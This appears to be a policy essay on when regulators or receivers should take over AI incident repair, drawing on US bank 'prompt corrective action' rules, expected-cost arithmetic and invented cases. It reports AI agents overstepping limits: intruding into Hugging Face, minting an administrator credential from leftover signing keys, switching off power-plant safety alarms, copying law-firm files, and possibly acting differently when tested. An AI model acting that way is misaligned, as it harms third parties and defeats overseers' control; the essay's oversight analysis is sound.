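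The best argument for leaving a developer in charge of the investigation is that it knows the most, but that argument fails if the developer conceals what it knows. Outsiders can mistake slowness or a dispute about relevance for concealment, though, and California and OpenAI already disagree about which of these happened in their case. A law could reduce such disagreements by listing in advance the records a developer must hand over, such as transcripts, network logs, alerts and restart approvals, and by setting a deadline. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) similarly recommends that contracts between developers and the firms that test their models set notification times and require evidence to be preserved for a joint investigation.

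The size of the possible harm can justify bringing in an outsider before any repair has failed, even if the developer has been careful and candid. But possible harm is the hardest of these triggers to measure, and the developer usually knows the most about it.

If a bad repair could cause enormous harm, an outsider should verify the repair even if the developer has behaved perfectly. Taking control away from managers is more drastic, so it should normally also require concealment or a failed repair.

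### When confirmed harm comes too late

Many reporting rules apply only after an AI system has hurt someone. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that officials should act earlier when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the damage. For example, a developer may notice that its model has helped a user with a chemical weapon but never learn what the user did next. The doctors who treat the victims may have no reason to suspect that an AI model was involved.

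Under the World Health Organization's regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose treating three kinds of AI failure the same way: a model helping someone with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. Their criteria are for deciding when a failure needs international coordination, but the reasoning applies equally to bringing in an outside authority within a country.

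The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five called for full escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for no international response. Ten cases is a small sample, and the researchers had to use their own judgement, so the exercise doesn't show how often the criteria would be right. It does provide a good reason to count related incidents together. At its peak, the image generator Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, and judging each image separately would have missed how serious this was.

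The Hugging Face intrusion meets these conditions fairly well. A trigger for loss of control could have stopped the tests after the alert of 27 June, before OpenAI knew of any outside victim. A trigger that required confirmed harm would not have applied until 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion.

Existing AI rules contain few automatic triggers for passing control to an outsider or for returning it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the act leaves comparable action against a general-purpose model to the European Commission's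 discretion.

### How automatic triggers worked in banking

American bank regulators had wide discretion until 1991, and they often used it timidly. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Capital is roughly the owners' stake in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. In about half the cases, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the cause of the shortage. The regulators preferred to work informally with managers. Related testimony, also titled *Bank Supervision*, found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, and that regulators should have been tougher in 37 of the 72 cases. The testimony called for a "tripwire system".

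Congress created one that December. Under prompt corrective action, regulators sort banks into five categories and must act more forcefully as capital falls. The table gives the thresholds that applied during the financial crisis. The first two columns of figures show capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, where a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. The third shows core capital as a share of all assets.

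| Category | Total capital | Core capital | Core capital, unweighted | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | Normal supervision |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Normal supervision, with limits on some deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | A recovery plan, usually within 45 days, and limits on growth |
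| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Stronger measures, which can include dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | — | — | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | A receiver within 90 days, unless regulators document a better course |

A bank had to pass all three tests to count as adequately capitalised, and failing any one put it in a lower category.

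The law, in the U.S. Code, also subjects an undercapitalised bank to the harsher treatment of the next category if it doesn't carry out its recovery plan, even if its capital has not fallen further. Regulators can then make the bank dismiss senior managers, but only those who had been in office for more than 180 days before it became undercapitalised, so they can't use this power against a manager whom the bank had just hired to fix its problems. A dismissed manager who appeals has to prove that staying would materially help the bank recover.

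Regulators can still decide against appointing a receiver, but they need the FDIC's agreement and must write down their reasons and decide again every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised after about nine months, they must appoint a receiver unless the bank is solvent and improving and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable. This seems a sensible compromise, because it lets officials make exceptions without letting them put off a decision indefinitely.

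The results were disappointing. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the deposit insurance fund. Only 30 were open, adequately capitalised and off the regulators' list of problem banks at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without ever triggering the rules. The typical loss was 27.7% of assets at failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1% at those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, the process appeared to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

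Capital was a poor warning sign, at least on its own, because bad loans and unstable funding usually appear before a bank's capital falls. In a GAO model that included these earlier signs, the 25 banks that the rules had missed had about a 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. GAO built the model knowing which banks had failed, but it took most of its indicators from research published in the 1990s.

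The regulators had seen many of the signs too. More than four-fifths of the failed banks GAO checked had been on a watch list, typically for 631 days before they failed. Yet half of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 had faced no enforcement action until their last six months. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, concluded, however, that the regulators had applied the rules appropriately but that the sudden downturn and the focus on capital had limited what the rules could do.

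GAO's figures probably understate the rules' benefits. FDIC officials said banks held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and a study of banks that crossed them leaves out the failures this prevented. The comparison also uses just 25 banks that failed without triggering the rules, and these tended to be larger.

GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. They considered the idea but did not adopt it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). Then Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that Silicon Valley Bank's assets had grown by 198% in two years, against 33% at a typical comparable bank. It also found that regulators had raised concerns about both banks for years without escalating in time. The FDIC has since told its examiners to consider escalating problems that a bank leaves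 uncorrected. This instruction would have applied to Signature as early as 2019, but examiners could still have decided not to escalate. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted on GAO's advice to write new triggers into law.

As with falling capital, by the time anyone can measure confirmed harm from AI, it may be too late for the simpler remedies. Better signals would include agents gaining administrator rights, monitoring being switched off during a risky test, or a severe alert that staff can't explain. These signals will produce some false alarms, so they should trigger a limited response, such as a pause and a call to the regulator.

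### How much harm justifies the cost?

The following numbers are invented. Let L be the loss if someone accepts a bad repair and the system fails again. A developer working alone accepts a bad repair 30% of the time. The rate falls to 18% if an outsider verifies the developer's repair, and to 15% under a receiver. Compared with the developer working alone, verification adds $35 million in delay and fees, and a receiver adds $150 million.

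The expected cost of each arrangement is the chance of a bad repair multiplied by L, plus the extra expense:

- Developer alone: 0.30 × L
- Developer repairs, outsider verifies: 0.18 × L + $35 million
- Receiver: 0.15 × L + $150 million

Verification costs $35 million and reduces the chance of a bad repair by 12 percentage points, so it is worth paying for when L is above about $290 million ($35 million ÷ 0.12). A receiver costs another $115 million and reduces the chance by another three points, so adding one is worthwhile only when L is above about $3.8 billion ($115 million ÷ 0.03).

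| Loss from a bad repair (L) | Developer alone | Outsider verifies | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $30 million | $53 million | $165 million |
| $1 billion | $300 million | $215 million | $300 million |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | $1.84 billion | $1.65 billion |

L is the loss from the next failure, not the last one. An agent that steals a few passwords may do little damage, but the same fault in an agent with access to a payment network could be extremely expensive.

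The choice depends heavily on whether a receiver would drive out key staff. Suppose the chance of a bad repair under a receiver is 15% if the engineers stay and 40% if they leave. With a 5% risk that they leave, the average chance is 0.95 × 15% + 0.05 × 40%, or 16.25%, and a receiver is better than verification only if L exceeds about $6.6 billion. With a 10% risk, L has to exceed $23 billion. At 12%, the receiver's average reaches 18%, the same as verification, so the extra $115 million buys no reduction in risk, however large L is. A 12% risk doesn't seem pessimistic given the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI.

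Nobody has measured these percentages for AI, and the threshold for a receiver is sensitive to them. If a receiver could reduce bad repairs to 12%, the threshold would fall by half, to about $1.9 billion. The case for verification is more robust because the assumed difference in bad repairs is larger and verification costs less. Averages are also a poor guide to losses that no company could pay for, such as thousands of deaths, and it may be reasonable to spend more than the calculation suggests to prevent them.

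### Three invented cases

**A prompt, candid disclosure.** During a test, a developer's shopping agent gets into a real retailer's system and cancels 300 orders. The developer stops it within an hour, tells the retailer that afternoon and gives an outside reviewer complete logs two days later. Because the developer has hidden nothing and no repair has failed, it should lead the repair. Whether it can also approve the restart depends on L. If the agent could only have disrupted a few shops, the developer's own tests may be enough. If it could have reached the payment systems of thousands of shops, an outsider should verify the repair first, because the developer's candour doesn't show that the repair worked. If the investigation later finds that an engineer skipped a safety check, the developer may owe the retailer more, but it can still lead the repair.

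An agent that schedules maintenance for a power company turns off safety alarms because they slow it down. The developer retrains it and declares the problem fixed. Five weeks later, the agent turns off safety alarms at another power company, using a different method.

After one botched repair, the estimated chance that this developer will botch the next one should rise above 30%. Suppose 30% was the average across two equally common kinds of developer, one that botches 10% of repairs and one that botches 50%. The chance that this developer is the worse kind is now (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.30, or 83%, which makes the chance of another bad repair about 43%. If an outsider still catches two in five bad repairs, 26% of all repairs will be bad and go uncaught, and a receiver becomes worthwhile when L is above about $1 billion instead of $3.8 billion.

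A large power cut could cost that much. An outsider should at least control the restart, and a court could reasonably put a receiver in charge of testing and releasing this agent while the managers keep running the rest of the company. The calculation assumes that the managers are the problem. If the engineers are the problem, the receiver will inherit them and do worse than 15%.

**Withheld logs.** An agent copies confidential files from a law firm over nine days. The developer hands over logs for two of those days and says it lost the rest. An employee then shows the regulator that the missing logs exist.

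Verification helps little when the verifier sees only part of the evidence. Suppose the share of repairs that are bad rises to 40% with the developer alone and 35% with verification, but stays at 15% with a receiver, who can open every file. Verification is then never the cheapest choice, because the developer alone costs least up to an L of $600 million and a receiver costs least above that.

It would be perverse to leave this developer alone because L was only $500 million. A court could start by putting an outsider in charge of only the records, which would disturb the engineers very little. If the logs are complete, verification becomes useful again. If the developer has destroyed some of them, or keeps obstructing the outsider, the case for a receiver is much stronger. The law should treat unexplained gaps in required records like hidden records, since otherwise a developer with damaging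 logs would do better to delete them.

### Handing control back

The order that brings in an outsider should also specify how the outsider leaves. Perez found that none of the forty AI instruments fully sets out when a stopped system may resume. Officials had to improvise after the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method of bypassing its safeguards, and access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July. Restoring access gradually, based on evidence, was sensible. But the government had disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the filter addressed its real concern.

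The first condition for returning control should be that the system passes tests the developer did not choose. An outsider should set the pass mark before seeing the results and try to reproduce both the original failure and variations the developer hasn't seen. The tests should also cover anything the agents left behind. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a model in a separate OpenAI test found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Retraining the earlier agents would not have removed that material.

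A period without recurrence should follow, preferably measured in runs rather than days. If a fault appears once in every 1,000 runs on average, there is only about a 5% chance that 3,000 runs would all be clean with the fault still present. The rule of thumb is to divide three by the failure rate. The three intrusions in Anthropic's first review came to roughly one in every 47,000 test runs. On the crude assumption that this rate is constant, a developer would need about 141,000 clean runs to be similarly confident of a repair. Deliberate attacks on the system are useful because they can provoke a rare failure much sooner. The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test, so some of the runs should be ordinary work under close monitoring.

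Checks have to continue after the outsider leaves, because violations fell under corporate monitors but the improvement seems to have faded after the monitors left. The banking law requires the owner of an undercapitalised bank to guarantee its recovery plan until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. An AI developer could similarly face unannounced tests six and eighteen months after the handover, and again before it runs any more capable model with its safety filters off. It should pay for the tests in advance, so that it can't later claim it is unable to afford them.

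Different powers should end in different ways. Because receivers can stay for decades, a receivership should lapse unless the receiver shows a judge every few months why it is still necessary. The developer should need approval to restart the system until it passes its tests, unlike under the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders would expire. A receiver could return control of hiring and budgets first and the decision to restart last. If a follow-up test fails, that decision should go straight back to the outsider, without a new lawsuit.
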